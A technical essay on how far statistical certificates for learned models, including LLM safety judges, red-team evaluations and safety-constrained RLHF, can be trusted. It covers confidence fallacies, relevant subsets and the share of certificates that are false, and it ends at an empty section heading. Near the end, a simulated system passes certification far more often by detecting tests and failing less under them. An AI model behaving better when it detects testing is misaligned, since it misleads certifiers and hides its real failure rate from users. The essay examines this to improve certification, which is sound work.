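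In Lamb and colleagues' certificates, both prompts and replies vary. The sample consists of labeled prompt-reply pairs, and the guarantee limits how often a judge mislabels a new pair. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with about 300,000 such pairs, their tightest bounds on the judges' error ranged from 16.9% to 22.6% at 95% confidence. The developer needs a new certificate after any change to the model that writes the replies, its system prompt or its sampling settings, even if the judge hasn't changed.

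For policies, which choose actions for a robot or other agent, the sample often has two levels. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, certify a finished policy on tasks it has not seen. They draw tasks at random and run the policy many times on each one. If $J$ is the policy's average performance on a task and $B$ is the required level, the guarantee is

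$$\Pr_{\text{tasks, runs}}\Big[\,\Pr_{\text{new task}}\big[\,J \ge B\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

In their toy example, an agent has to take five steps without slipping, and the tasks differ in how slippery the floor is. They use 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each, at 99% confidence. Delta has to cover both the risk that the sampled tasks are unusually easy and the risk that the runs make the policy look better on a task than it is. More runs reduce only the second risk. Even if the runs revealed $J$ exactly and the policy met the requirement on all 250 tasks, the arithmetic of the 459-case test would still give an epsilon of 1.8%.

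*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) certifies simulated robots during training. Delta covers the random draw of a batch of recorded episodes, and the bound is a lower limit on the average return of policies drawn from a posterior. The trained policy is the center of that posterior, so the certificate does not directly cover it. The paper also computes new certificates as training continues, and delta applies to each batch separately.

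The steps within an episode depend on one another, so the bound needs the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the system much. Zitouni and colleagues have to estimate this from data. The bound's margin grows with the square root of the mixing time, so an estimate of a quarter of the true value halves the margin. They therefore lean toward high estimates, but delta doesn't cover the chance that the estimate is still too low.

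The table lists the random draws, the fixed quantities and the failure event for each certificate.

| Certificate | Random | Fixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | Training sample | Model class, data distribution | The gap between sample error and true error is too large for at least one model |
| PAC-Bayes | Training sample | Prior, data distribution | The average error under some posterior exceeds its bound |
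| Single-draw PAC-Bayes | Training sample and drawn model | Prior, learning algorithm | The gap is too large for the drawn model |
| Conformal, marginal | Calibration set and new case | Trained model | One set misses the correct label |
| Conformal, two-layer | Calibration set | Trained model | Coverage of new cases is below $1-\varepsilon$ |
| Randomized smoothing | Noise at one input | Classifier, input | The lower bound on $p$ is too high, so the radius may be too large |
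| Statistical model checking | Simulated runs | Model of the system | The estimate is off by more than $w$ |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Prompt, language model, settings | The probability of harm is outside the interval |
| *BEAVER* | Prompts | Language model, prompt collection | The share of risky prompts is outside the interval |
| Lamb and colleagues | Labeled prompt–reply pairs | Reply-writing model, settings | A judge's true error exceeds its bound |
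| Schnitzer and colleagues | Tasks and runs | Policy, task distribution | The policy meets the requirement on too few new tasks |
| Zitouni and colleagues | Recorded episodes | Prior, environment | The average return under some posterior is below its bound |

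## What can be said once the training sample is fixed?

Suppose someone draws 100 labeled points, runs the threshold learner, and gets a threshold of 0.592. The certificate bounds the true error at 3% with 95.2% confidence. If the correct threshold $t$ is 0.6, the certificate is true. If $t$ is 0.63, the true error is 3.8% and the certificate is false. The user doesn't know which is the case, but the 95.2% is a probability over random draws of the sample, not the probability that this particular certificate is true.

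In symbols, let $Z(S)$ be 1 if the model trained on sample $S$ meets its bound and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,Z(S)=1\,\big] = 0.952, \qquad \Pr\big[\,Z(S)=1 \,\big|\, S=s\,\big] = Z(s) \in \{0,1\}.$$

Given the sample $s$, the probability that the bound holds is either 0 or 1, because the learner is deterministic. Every repetition that produces $s$ also produces the same model with the same true error, so the bound holds in all of them or in none. If a learner makes random choices, this is true once those choices are also fixed.

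Averaging the zeros and ones over all samples gives 95.2%, so the two probabilities are consistent. The disagreement is about what the owner of one model should do with that number.

### Acting without believing

Neyman advised stating the bound and acting on it. In a 1941 passage quoted in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016), he wrote that statisticians decide to "behave as if we actually knew" that the true value lies within the limits. He added that this involves no belief about the value. He thought the reasoning ended with the derivation of the procedure.

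The long-run record of people who follow the rule justifies it, whether or not their problems are alike. Neyman (1977) later let the chosen error rates differ as well, and noted that over a long series of hypothesis tests, the frequency of the errors these rates control will be close to the average of the rates. The same arithmetic applies to bounds on learned models. If a company trains 100 models with bounds at delta = 5% and 100 unrelated models with bounds at delta = 1%, at most six of the bounds will be false on average.

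That helps the company, but not someone who has to decide how far to trust one of the 200 models. Mayo (1982) defended Neyman's theory by arguing that its critics have a different view of what statistical inference is for, and that their objections give no grounds for rejecting it. This defense is reasonable on the theory's own terms, but it doesn't tell the owner of one model how far to trust it.

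### Why the confidence level may not carry over

Morey and colleagues use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the inference that, because a procedure's intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, a particular interval contains it with probability 95%. Their simplest counterexample is a "trivial interval" for the average of a population. A statistician takes two observations. If the first is larger, the interval contains every number, and otherwise it contains none. The interval contains the average 50% of the time, but anyone who sees the interval knows whether it does.

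Bounds on a model's error can also be uninformative. A program could ignore the training sample and announce at random either "true error at most 100%", with probability 95%, or "true error below 0%", with probability 5%. The first announcement is always true and the second is always false, so the program satisfies a PAC-style guarantee at delta = 5%, although nobody would have 95% confidence in either announcement.

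Their main example is less artificial. A 10-meter submersible is lost, and rescuers need to lower a line to the hatch at its exact middle. Two bubbles rise from independent, uniformly random places along its length. One procedure uses the stretch between the bubbles as the interval for the hatch's position. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so 50% of the time the bubbles come from opposite sides and the interval contains the hatch.

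If the bubbles appear half a meter apart, the interval probably misses the hatch, because only about 5% of pairs this close together have the hatch between them. If they appear nine meters apart, they must have come from near opposite ends, so the hatch is certainly between them. The 50% figure is correct as an average over all pairs, but it doesn't describe either of these pairs well.

Morey and colleagues also point out that different 50% procedures can give nested intervals for the same two bubbles. If each interval had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, the probability that the hatch lay between the inner and outer limits would be zero. Lee (2026) simulated two such procedures in *Confidence as Forecast*. Each procedure's interval contained the hatch while the other's missed it about 8.5% of the time, so the hatch lay between the inner and outer limits in about 17% of cases.

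PAC bounds nest too, but without this contradiction. For the learner with 1,000 candidate thresholds, the union bound gives a true error of at most 9.4% at delta = 5%, while a direct analysis gives about 3% at the same delta. Both can be true because delta is only an upper limit on the probability that a bound fails, so each bound holds with probability at least 95%. If each held with probability exactly 95%, the error would never be between 3% and 9.4%.

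These examples show that a confidence level can be wrong for a particular interval if the data give more information about whether the interval contains the true value. They don't show that it is wrong when the data give no such information.

### Letting a known frequency guide belief

Most people give heads a probability of one half even after a coin has landed, if it is still covered. Philosophers call this direct inference. Someone who knows only how often something happens in a class of cases, and nothing more specific about a particular case, uses that frequency as a degree of belief about it. For the threshold learner, this reasoning gives 95.2% confidence that the bound holds for the trained model, as long as nothing about the sample suggests otherwise.

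Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, argues that frequentists already reason this way in medicine. A flu test detects 75% of infections and gives a false positive for 2% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients have the flu, 81% of those who test positive have it, and a doctor can use this number to decide on treatment. A doctor who insisted that the probability is either 0 or 1, because the patient either has the flu or doesn't, would get little use out of the test.

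This is a good argument against the idea that a settled fact can only have a probability of 0 or 1. But the 81% depends on how common the flu is. If only 1% of patients had it, the same positive result would mean about a 27% chance of flu. The threshold learner's 95.2% doesn't depend on how common each value of $t$ is, because it is the same for every $t$ that is not too close to 0. A probability that takes the particular sample into account may depend on this.

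The condition that nothing more specific is known also limits what many PAC bounds can support, because they are highly conservative. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) holds that a 95% level can guide belief in a single case only if 19:1 odds are roughly fair given the available information. That rules out pathological intervals like the trivial one, intervals that leave out substantial information, and highly conservative intervals. For the union bound with 1,000 candidate thresholds, fair odds would be about 20,000:1. Direct inference from such a bound can support at most the claim that it holds with at least 95% probability.

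### The confidence level as a forecast

In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee makes the case for 95% without appealing to degrees of belief. He treats the confidence level like a weather forecast. A forecaster states a probability $q$ that the interval is true and later receives a penalty that depends on $q$ and on the outcome. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the interval is true and 0 if it is false. If the procedure gives a true interval with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

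$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 .$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only at $q=p$. The confidence level is therefore the best forecast among those that give the same number for every sample. Lee proves this for all strictly proper scoring rules and for every value of the unknown quantity. He notes that Neyman's advice to state that the interval contains the unknown quantity amounts to a forecast of 100%, which scores worse than the confidence level.

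The proof assumes that the procedure is right with probability exactly $1-\delta$ for every value of the unknown quantity, but a PAC bound may be right far more often than stated. The best constant forecast is then that higher frequency, which a user can't calculate from the guarantee alone.

The forecast can change after the data arrive. Suppose a visible feature of the sample, such as the width of the interval, affects how often the interval contains the unknown quantity, and does so in the same way for every value of that quantity. Lee proves that a forecaster should then use the frequency among samples with that feature. In the submarine example, always forecasting success gives an average Brier penalty of 0.5, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Using the distance between the bubbles reduces the penalty to about 0.12. If they are 2.5 meters apart, the right forecast is 33%. When no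 feature works in the same way for every value, Lee's default is the confidence level.

Lee also uses a game to argue against Neyman. A street performer hides a range of dollar amounts under each of three cups, and exactly one range contains a secret amount. The player picks a cup, and the performer removes a losing cup from the other two. As in the Monty Hall problem, a player who switches wins two times out of three. Lee argues that players who follow Neyman would stay with their first cup, either because they can't assign it a probability or because they have declared it the winner. This seems unfair to Neyman, who could recommend always switching because it wins more often in the long run. Neyman's approach has more trouble when the right action depends on what a particular sample looks like.

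### What the threshold learner's sample reveals

The threshold learner uses only the largest positive point in its sample, but the user can also see the smallest negative one. The correct threshold must lie between them. If these points are 0.592 and 0.612, the gap is 0.02 wide, so the model's true error can't be more than 2% and the 3% bound certainly holds. If the gap is 0.06 wide, the bound could be true or false.

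To find how often it is false, let $a$ be the distance from the largest positive point up to $t$, which is the model's true error, and let $b$ be the distance from $t$ up to the smallest negative point. The visible gap is $g=a+b$. The two distances exceed given values $a_0$ and $b_0$ only if all $n$ points miss the strip from $t-a_0$ to $t+b_0$, so

$$\Pr\big[\,a>a_0,\; b>b_0\,\big] = (1-a_0-b_0)^n .$$

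Differentiating with respect to both distances gives their joint density, $n(n-1)(1-a-b)^{n-2}$. It depends only on the sum $a+b$, so for a given gap, all ways of dividing it between $a$ and $b$ are equally likely. Among samples with a gap of width $g$, the true error is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and $g$. The value of $t$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same for every $t$, provided that $t$ is not so close to 0 or 1 that the strip runs off the end. For gaps wider than 0.03,

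$$\Pr\big[\,\text{true error} > 0.03 \,\big|\, \text{gap} = g\,\big] = 1-\frac{0.03}{g}.$$

The bound fails 25% of the time at a gap of 0.04, 50% at 0.06, and 70% at 0.1.

Like the original 95.2%, these probabilities are frequencies over repeated samples with $t$ fixed, but only over samples with the same visible gap.

The probability that the gap is wider than $g$ is $(1-g)^n + ng(1-g)^{n-1}$. The first term is the chance that no point falls in a strip of width $g$ just below $t$, and the second covers samples in which the nearest positive point is closer than $g$ but the whole gap is still wider. For 100 points and $g=0.03$, the gap is wider than $g$ in 19.5% of samples. The bound fails in about 24% of those samples and is certain to hold in the other 80.5% of all samples. The table gives rounded figures for 1,000 people who each drew their own sample.

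| Visible gap | Samples | False bounds | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 805 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 107 | 13 | 12% |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | 72 | 26 | 36% |
| Above 0.06 | 15 | 9 | 57% |

The false bounds add up to 48, as expected for a delta of 4.8%. However, 95.2% is the right forecast only for a gap of about 0.0315. It is too low for the 805 people whose bound is certain to hold, and far too high for most of the others. Morey and colleagues' warning therefore applies fully to this learner.

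Always saying that the bound holds gives an average Brier score of 0.048, where lower is better. Always saying 95.2% gives 0.045, and a forecast based on the gap gives 0.031. The first two are close, so at high confidence levels, following Neyman's advice to act as if the bound were true raises the Brier score only slightly. But the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives an infinite penalty to someone who states 100% and is wrong.

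The user can also keep the confidence at 95.2% and adjust the ceiling to the gap. For any gap, the true error is below 95.2% of the gap's width with probability 95.2%, so the ceiling is about 1.9% for a gap of 0.02 and about 5.7% for a gap of 0.06. These ceilings hold 95.2% of the time among samples with any particular gap, and therefore also overall. The average gap for 100 points is about 0.02, so the average ceiling is about 1.9%, compared with the fixed 3%. The original bound was higher than necessary for most samples and too low for a few because it ignored the nearest negative point.

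All of this requires the user to know the input distribution, because the gap's width equals its probability only if inputs are uniformly distributed. If inputs cluster near $t$, a gap only 0.01 wide might contain 5% of them, so a narrow gap no longer guarantees that the bound holds. A wide gap can also be harmless. If inputs occur only at 0.3 and 0.7, each half the time, and $t$ is 0.5, the gap is 0.4 wide but the model practically never makes a mistake.

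A user who doesn't know the distribution could collect fresh unlabeled points and count how many fall in the gap. If none of 459 points do, the user can be 99% confident that the gap contains at most 1% of inputs, and the model can't make errors anywhere else. This needs no further labels, but the guarantee again has a delta, which now applies to the draw of the unlabeled points.

A sample belongs to several classes with different failure rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the sample has a gap of 0.06. The bound fails 4.8% of the time across all possible samples, 24% of the time across samples with a gap above 0.03, and 50% of the time across samples with a gap of exactly 0.06. In the class that contains only this sample, the bound fails either always or never, but a user who doesn't know $t$ can't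 tell which. The 50% rate comes from the narrowest of these classes whose failure rate the user can calculate without knowing $t$.

### Betting against the certificate

The statistician Ronald Fisher wanted probability statements to have no "recognizable subset", a group of cases that an observer can identify and for which the probability is different. Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, expressed this requirement as a betting game. Cousins (2011) describes the game in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, with an example from particle physics.

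Peter measures a quantity $\mu$ that can't be negative, such as the rate of a rare process. His instrument adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a reading $x$ may be negative. He announces that $\mu$ is at most $x+1.64$, which is true in 95% of experiments whatever $\mu$ is. Paula says he should therefore be willing to offer 19:1 odds on every announcement. She knows no more about $\mu$ than he does, but she can choose which announcements to bet against.

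Paula bets against him only if $x$ is below $-1.64$. His upper limit is then negative, so he is wrong and she wins every bet. She also makes money if she bets whenever $x$ is below 0, because she wins at least 10% of those bets and needs only 5% to break even at 19:1. Peter's 95% is correct over all experiments, but he offers the same odds on all of them even though he can tell from the readings that some of his announcements are worse than others.

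In Buehler's terms, Paula has found a negatively biased relevant subset. This is a group $C$ of samples, recognizable from the data, for which there is some $c>0$ such that

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{bound true} \,\big|\, S \in C\,\big] \;\le\; (1-\delta) - c \qquad \text{for every value of the unknown quantity.}$$

Because the condition holds for every value of $\mu$, Paula profits in the long run without knowing $\mu$. The subset is only semi-relevant if the frequency with which the bound holds is always below $1-\delta$ but can come arbitrarily close to it. A subset is positively biased if the bound holds in it more often than stated.

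For the threshold learner with uniform points, the samples with a gap above 0.03 form a negatively biased relevant subset for all $t$ between 0.03 and 0.97. The bound holds for 75.6% of them, compared with 95.2% of all samples. Someone who offered 20:1 odds on every certificate would lose an average of more than $4 for each dollar that an opponent bet against the certificates from these samples. The samples with a gap up to 0.03 form a positively biased relevant subset, because the bound always holds for them.

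Buehler's bettor profits only over many rounds. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) adds a betting market to get a result for a single case. In their example, two independent draws are each equally likely to be one below an unknown whole number, equal to it, or one above it. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger contains the unknown number with probability 7/9. But if the draws are 3 and 5, the number must be 4, and if both are 3, the interval contains it with probability only 1/3.

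Well-informed traders would set their prices by these figures. If someone still priced the interval at 7/9, a trader could make a guaranteed profit on a single pair of draws by buying from that person and selling to the well-informed traders, or the reverse. The same could happen with the threshold learner. If the gap is 0.06, a ticket that pays $1 if the bound holds would trade at 50 cents. A trader could buy it at that price and sell it for 95 cents to someone who relies on the certificate, keeping 45 cents whether or not the bound holds.

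Pawitan and colleagues conclude that a confidence level applies to an observed interval only if no relevant subset exists, meaning that no visible feature of the data would let an opponent improve on the stated odds. This condition makes precise the requirement in direct inference that nothing more specific is known.

### When the data offer no better odds

Some procedures meet this condition. Suppose someone measures a quantity that can be any number, with normal noise of known size, and reports the usual 95% interval around the reading. The reading shifts with the unknown quantity but gives no information about whether this measurement was a lucky one. Pawitan and colleagues prove that no relevant subset exists in such cases, and Lee's best forecast stays at 95% after the data arrive. Peter's problem has the same noise, but his quantity can't be below zero, so a reading near or below zero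 does give information about whether his measurement was a lucky one.

More generally, Pawitan and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, relevant subsets disappear if the confidence level uses all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. A confidence level based on the learned threshold alone doesn't, because it leaves out the nearest negative point. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* describes a related theorem, that not even semi-relevant subsets exist if the stated confidence is a posterior probability from a genuine prior distribution. The forecasts based on the gap meet this condition, since a Bayesian who started by treating all thresholds as equally likely would get the same numbers.

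Semi-relevant subsets are common, and most statisticians don't regard them as a serious defect. Casella reports that Student's t interval, the standard interval for the mean of normal data, has negatively biased semi-relevant subsets but no negatively biased relevant ones. The statistician G. K. Robinson, who proved the second part, concluded that excluding relevant subsets was about the right standard. The distinction can be subtle. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) finds that the obvious subsets in its problem, samples with unusually high or unusually low values of one statistic, don't meet the strict definition of a relevant subset. A subset that combines extremely low and very high values appears to meet it, but the paper treats this only as supporting evidence because that subset is a less natural one to single out.

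The strict definition has a loophole that matters for PAC bounds. Cousins points out that if a bound is certain to hold for even one value of the unknown quantity, no negatively biased relevant subset can include samples that this value might produce. If $t$ is below 0.03, the threshold learner's true error can never be above 3%, so an opponent who bet against every certificate with a gap above 0.03 would lose every bet. Once such values of $t$ are allowed, the samples behind those certificates no longer count as a relevant subset, even though the certificates are as unreliable as before for other values of $t$. Cousins argues that this technicality is no reason to dismiss the problem. He suggests checking only the values for which the procedure is right exactly as often as stated, but is not sure that this is the best repair.

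PAC guarantees often have this loophole because they cover every distribution, including easy ones that rarely produce a bad model. In the example with inputs only at 0.3 and 0.7, the gap is always wide and the bound practically always holds. Samples with a wide gap are therefore not a relevant subset for someone who knows nothing about the distribution. Nobody can calculate a better confidence figure for these samples that works for every distribution, but the stated confidence may still be wrong for them.

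The 459-case test shows how little the absence of a relevant subset can mean. The visible feature is a pass, which raises the frequency of true certificates to 100% for models with a true error of 1% or lower and lowers it to zero for all others. Because the frequency moves in both directions, passing is not a relevant subset, and an opponent can't be sure of profiting from a bet against the certificate, even though the frequency after a pass isn't 99% for any model.

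Lee's default would still be to forecast 99% for every test, including those in which the model fails and gets no certificate. The models that passed are a selected group. Lee acknowledges that when no single refinement works for every value, choosing a different forecast requires further information, such as a prior. For certified models, that information is how many of the tested models had a true error above 1%.

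## How many certified models break their bound?

A certifying body that runs the 459-case test on many models will issue some false certificates. Delta limits the share of tests that end in a false certificate, but not the share of certificates that are false. If few models pass, most certificates can be false even at a delta of 1%.

Domingos derives the bound for a finite class of models and explains that the learner will probably either return a good model or "be unable to find a consistent hypothesis". A consistent hypothesis is a model that makes no mistakes on the training sample. He warns that the bound does not show that a model is probably good if it is consistent.

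The difference matters when a learner often finds no model that fits its sample. Take a class of 1,000 models and 1,146 training examples, enough for epsilon = delta = 1%. Suppose every model in the class has a true error just above 1%. By the union bound, at least one model fits the whole sample in fewer than 1% of draws. The learner returns nothing the rest of the time, so the guarantee holds, yet every model it does return breaks the 1% error bound. If the class contains the correct labelling, some model always fits the sample, so the learner always returns one, and at most 1% of the returned models break the bound.

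### Three ways to count false certificates

Tests of finished models have the same gap. Call a model unsafe if its true error is above 1%. Suppose a certifying body tests 1,000 models, each on its own sample of 459 cases. Of these, 900 have a true error just above 1%, and each has about a 1% chance of passing. The other 100 have a true error of 0.5%, and each has a $0.995^{459}$, or about 10%, chance of passing. On average, 9 unsafe models and 10 safe ones pass, so nearly half of the certificates are false.

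If 900 of the models are safe and 100 are unsafe, about 90 safe models and one unsafe model pass. The table compares the two cases.

| Frequency | 900 unsafe, 100 safe | 100 unsafe, 900 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass, as a share of unsafe models tested | 9 of 900, or 1% | 1 of 100, or 1% |
| False certificates, as a share of all tests | 9 of 1,000, or 0.9% | 1 of 1,000, or 0.1% |
| False certificates, as a share of certificates issued | 9 of 19, or 47% | 1 of 91, or 1.1% |

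Delta limits the pass rate among unsafe models, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe models tested. It also limits false certificates as a share of all tests, which equals the pass rate among unsafe models multiplied by the fraction of tested models that are unsafe. But the share of issued certificates that are false can be anything from 0% to 100%.

In symbols, let $\pi$ be the fraction of tested models that are unsafe, $u$ the pass rate among unsafe models, and $s$ the pass rate among safe ones. Then

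$$\text{false share of certificates} \;=\; \frac{\pi u}{\pi u + (1-\pi)s} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{\text{overall pass rate}} .$$

The denominator of the fraction is the overall pass rate, and the numerator is at most $\delta$, which gives the ceiling on the right. With 19 passes in 1,000 tests, the ceiling is 53%, close to the actual 47%. With 91 passes, the ceiling is 11%, ten times the actual share, because it must hold even if nearly all the tested models are unsafe.

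The expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false is called the false discovery rate. Domingos recommends controlling it when a learner tests many hypotheses. He gives the example of 1,000 mutual funds that each have an even chance of beating the market in any year. At least one is quite likely to beat it ten years in a row. Each fund has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, but if no fund has any skill, every such record is due to luck.

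The term "false certification" can refer to different rows of the table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it for the probability that a model with a given rate of harmful output produces none during a test. For a model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time, the paper puts this probability at 73% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark with 313 prompts. Bringing it below 1% would take more than 4,603 prompts, and the largest of the eight benchmarks in the comparison has 2,100. These figures are for a model with a known harm rate, so they don't depend on how many such models exist.

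Delta limits the fraction of all runs of a procedure that produce a failing certificate, which is easy to confuse with the fraction of issued certificates that fail. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) certifies rules for when a language model should decline to answer, and checks them by repeating the whole procedure 100 times for each model. Its standard is that violations "among issued certificates" should occur in at most about a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions. For one small model, 18 of the 100 repetitions produced a certificate, and one of those 18 certificates failed on held-out data. That is about 6% of the certificates but 1% of the repetitions. Delta applies to the 1%, so the 6% would not show a problem even if delta were 5%.

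### Learners that can answer "no solution found"

Some learning algorithms test their own output and return nothing if it fails. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call an algorithm $a$ "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, if it satisfies

$$\Pr_{D}\big[\,g(a(D)) \le 0\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

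Here $D$ is the data set, the only source of randomness, and $a(D)$ is what the algorithm returns after training on $D$. The user chooses $g$, a measure of undesirable behavior that is above zero for unacceptable models. For example, $g$ could be the difference between a model's average prediction errors for men and for women, minus the largest difference the user will accept. A user who sets several constraints chooses a separate delta for each.

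The algorithms that Thomas and colleagues built use one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to calculate an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate, at confidence $1-\delta$. Each algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found" (NSF). The guarantee covers this output too, because the framework defines $g(\text{NSF})$ to be at most zero. An algorithm that always returns NSF therefore satisfies the guarantee, and Thomas and colleagues call it "trivially Seldonian".

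They explain the guarantee by imagining many complete training sets, and say that at most roughly $100\delta\%$ of the resulting models would behave undesirably. This is correct only if the total includes runs that return NSF. At $\delta = 5\%$, up to 50 of 1,000 training runs may produce an unacceptable model. If the other 950 return NSF, the guarantee still holds even though every model the algorithm delivers is unacceptable.

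The University of Massachusetts website *AI Safety* gives two reasons why an algorithm may need to return "No Solution Found" (NSF). The user may ask for very high confidence but supply little data, or may ask for something impossible, such as a model that meets several conflicting definitions of fairness. If the demands are impossible, the guarantee makes it rare for the algorithm to return a model, but every model it does return violates them.

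A shortage of data has a less predictable effect. Thomas and colleagues tested two algorithms on synthetic data about job applicants, with a limit on discrimination and a delta of 5%. One used a bound that is valid for any distribution, and needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time. The other used Student's t-test, which is only approximately valid here, and needed about 10,000. The first algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit, so the few models an algorithm returns can still be good even when it often answers NSF.

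NSF is a harmless answer if there is a fallback. In another of their examples, an algorithm adjusts the insulin doses of a simulated diabetes patient, and NSF leaves the existing treatment in place. But a patient whose treatment does change would want to know how often such changes are harmful, which delta doesn't limit.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to language models, with a limit on the average harmfulness of replies as scored by another model. The proof bounds the probability that a candidate is unsafe and passes the safety test. The last step of the proof is that the candidate is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, which doesn't follow. If training produced only unsafe candidates, the test would reject nearly all of them, but the probability of a safe candidate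 would still be zero. The theorem is sound under its assumption of normally distributed averages, because it concerns what the algorithm returns, which can be NSF instead of a candidate.

### A task where every certificate was false

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, acknowledge that their delta limits the probability of "certifying and violating", not the probability of a violation given a certificate. Their method selects recorded episodes from which a simulated robot can learn. The certified bound is that at most 25% of the selected episodes are unsafe, at delta = 10%. In their main experiments, the certificate is based on a calibration sample of 200 labeled episodes. If no selection passes the test, the method issues no certificate.

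They checked the guarantee by redrawing the calibration sample 2,000 times in each of many settings. In every setting, at most 7.8% of the draws produced a false certificate, so the guarantee held. But on a task called Ant, fewer than 1% of the draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. Even among the episodes that the method ranked safest, more than 25% were unsafe, so the method, like the learner whose class contains only bad models, could issue a certificate only when the sample was misleading.

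Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting the certification rate with each certificate, and dividing delta by it to get a ceiling on the share of certificates that are false. On the PointGoal1 navigation task, they calculate that 200 labels produce a certificate in 66% of draws, which gives a ceiling of 15%. Raising the rate to 90% would take at least 360 labels and lower the ceiling to 11%. For Ant, the ceiling is more than 10, which provides no assurance because a share can't exceed 1.

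A user who has only one calibration sample can't redraw it 2,000 times, so Haroon and Fleming estimate the certification rate from the sample itself. But a sample with too few unsafe episodes may both lead to a false certificate and make certification look more common than it is.

### When most certificates are true

A defender of certificates could reply that developers rarely submit 900 unsafe models for every 100 safe ones. Chittepu and colleagues provide some evidence from training a small language model 30 times at delta = 10%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set. If the trials were independent, these results would imply with 95% confidence that the pass rate is above 90%, and therefore that at most about 11% of passing models are unsafe, barely above delta.

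The trials resampled a single data set, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent trials would be. They also don't show how well the safety test works. The certificates were true because training produced only safe models, which left the test with no unsafe candidates to reject.

A more powerful test, one that safe models pass more often, also helps. Suppose the certifying body runs 2,010 cases instead of 459 and allows up to 10 failures. A model with a true error just above 1% still passes about 1% of the time, but a model with a true error of 0.5% passes about 58% of the time instead of 10%. With 900 unsafe models and 100 safe ones, the false share falls from 47% to about 13%. Even if every safe model passed, the false share would be about 8%, or 9 of 109 certificates.

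Getting the false share below 8% with this mix requires a lower pass rate among unsafe models, but lowering delta can also reduce the test's power. At delta = 0.1%, the test with no failures allowed takes 688 cases, and on average 0.9 unsafe models and only 3.2 of the 100 safe ones pass. The false share is then about 22%, roughly half of what it was with delta ten times larger. The body would do better to lower delta and allow some failures in a much longer test.

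The example also assumes that the unsafe models barely exceed the ceiling, so a user who relied on one of the false certificates would underestimate the error rate only slightly. If the 900 had a true error of 2% instead, fewer than one in 10,000 of them would pass, and less than 1% of the certificates would be false, rather than 47%. A certifying body should care about how far false certificates understate the error rate as well as how many there are, and the false share measures only the number.

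### What a certifying body would need to record

The share of certified models that break their bound depends on which models developers submit, so a certifying body can't calculate it from the test's design. Anyone who knows the pass rate can calculate a ceiling on that share by dividing delta by the pass rate, but this requires a record of failed tests as well as passes. If the body publishes only its certificates, outsiders who see 19 certified models can't tell whether they came from 20 tests or 1,000.

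The records should also link repeated tests of the same model. A model with a true error just above 1% passes a single test about 1% of the time, but a developer who resubmits it for up to ten independent tests has about a 9.5% chance of getting it certified. False certificates still make up at most 1% of the tests, but the share of unsafe models that eventually pass can be far higher.

A body that records the number of failures in each test, not just "pass" or "fail", also has evidence about how many models are unsafe. A model with a true error of 1% fails about 4.6 of the 459 cases on average, while one with 0.5% fails about 2.3. The average over all 1,000 models is therefore about 4.4 failures if 900 are unsafe and 2.5 if 100 are.

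The most direct method is to retest a random sample of the certified models on many more cases. On 10,000 new cases, a model with a true error just above 1% would fail about 100, give or take 10, and a model with a true error of 0.5% would fail about 50, give or take 7. The retests would reveal most of the false certificates in the sample, and the body would need to run long tests only on models that had already passed.

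If the body certifies systems repeatedly, it also has to decide whether to limit the chance of issuing any false certificate or the share of certificates that are false. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates 24 rounds of certification under different schedules for allocating the allowed error. In its harder scenario, a "fixed reset" schedule issued 16 certificates on average. The chance of at least one false certificate over the 24 rounds was 23%, but only 1.6% of the certificates were false. A "halving" schedule reduced these figures to about 1% and 0.3%, but it issued fewer than four certificates on average. The halving schedule makes sense if a single false certificate would be a disaster, but otherwise it withholds many certificates for a small reduction in the false share.

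None of these records help if a system fails less often in tests than in use. In the same simulations, one system has a true failure rate of 6%, which is above the permitted limit. It passes a 400-case test 0.2% of the time if it can't distinguish the test from normal use, but 74% of the time if it always detects the test and fails less often as a result. Retesting it the same way would miss the problem again, so the certifying body also needs failure rates from actual use, or tests the system can't detect.

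## When does one minus delta agree with a Bayesian posterior?

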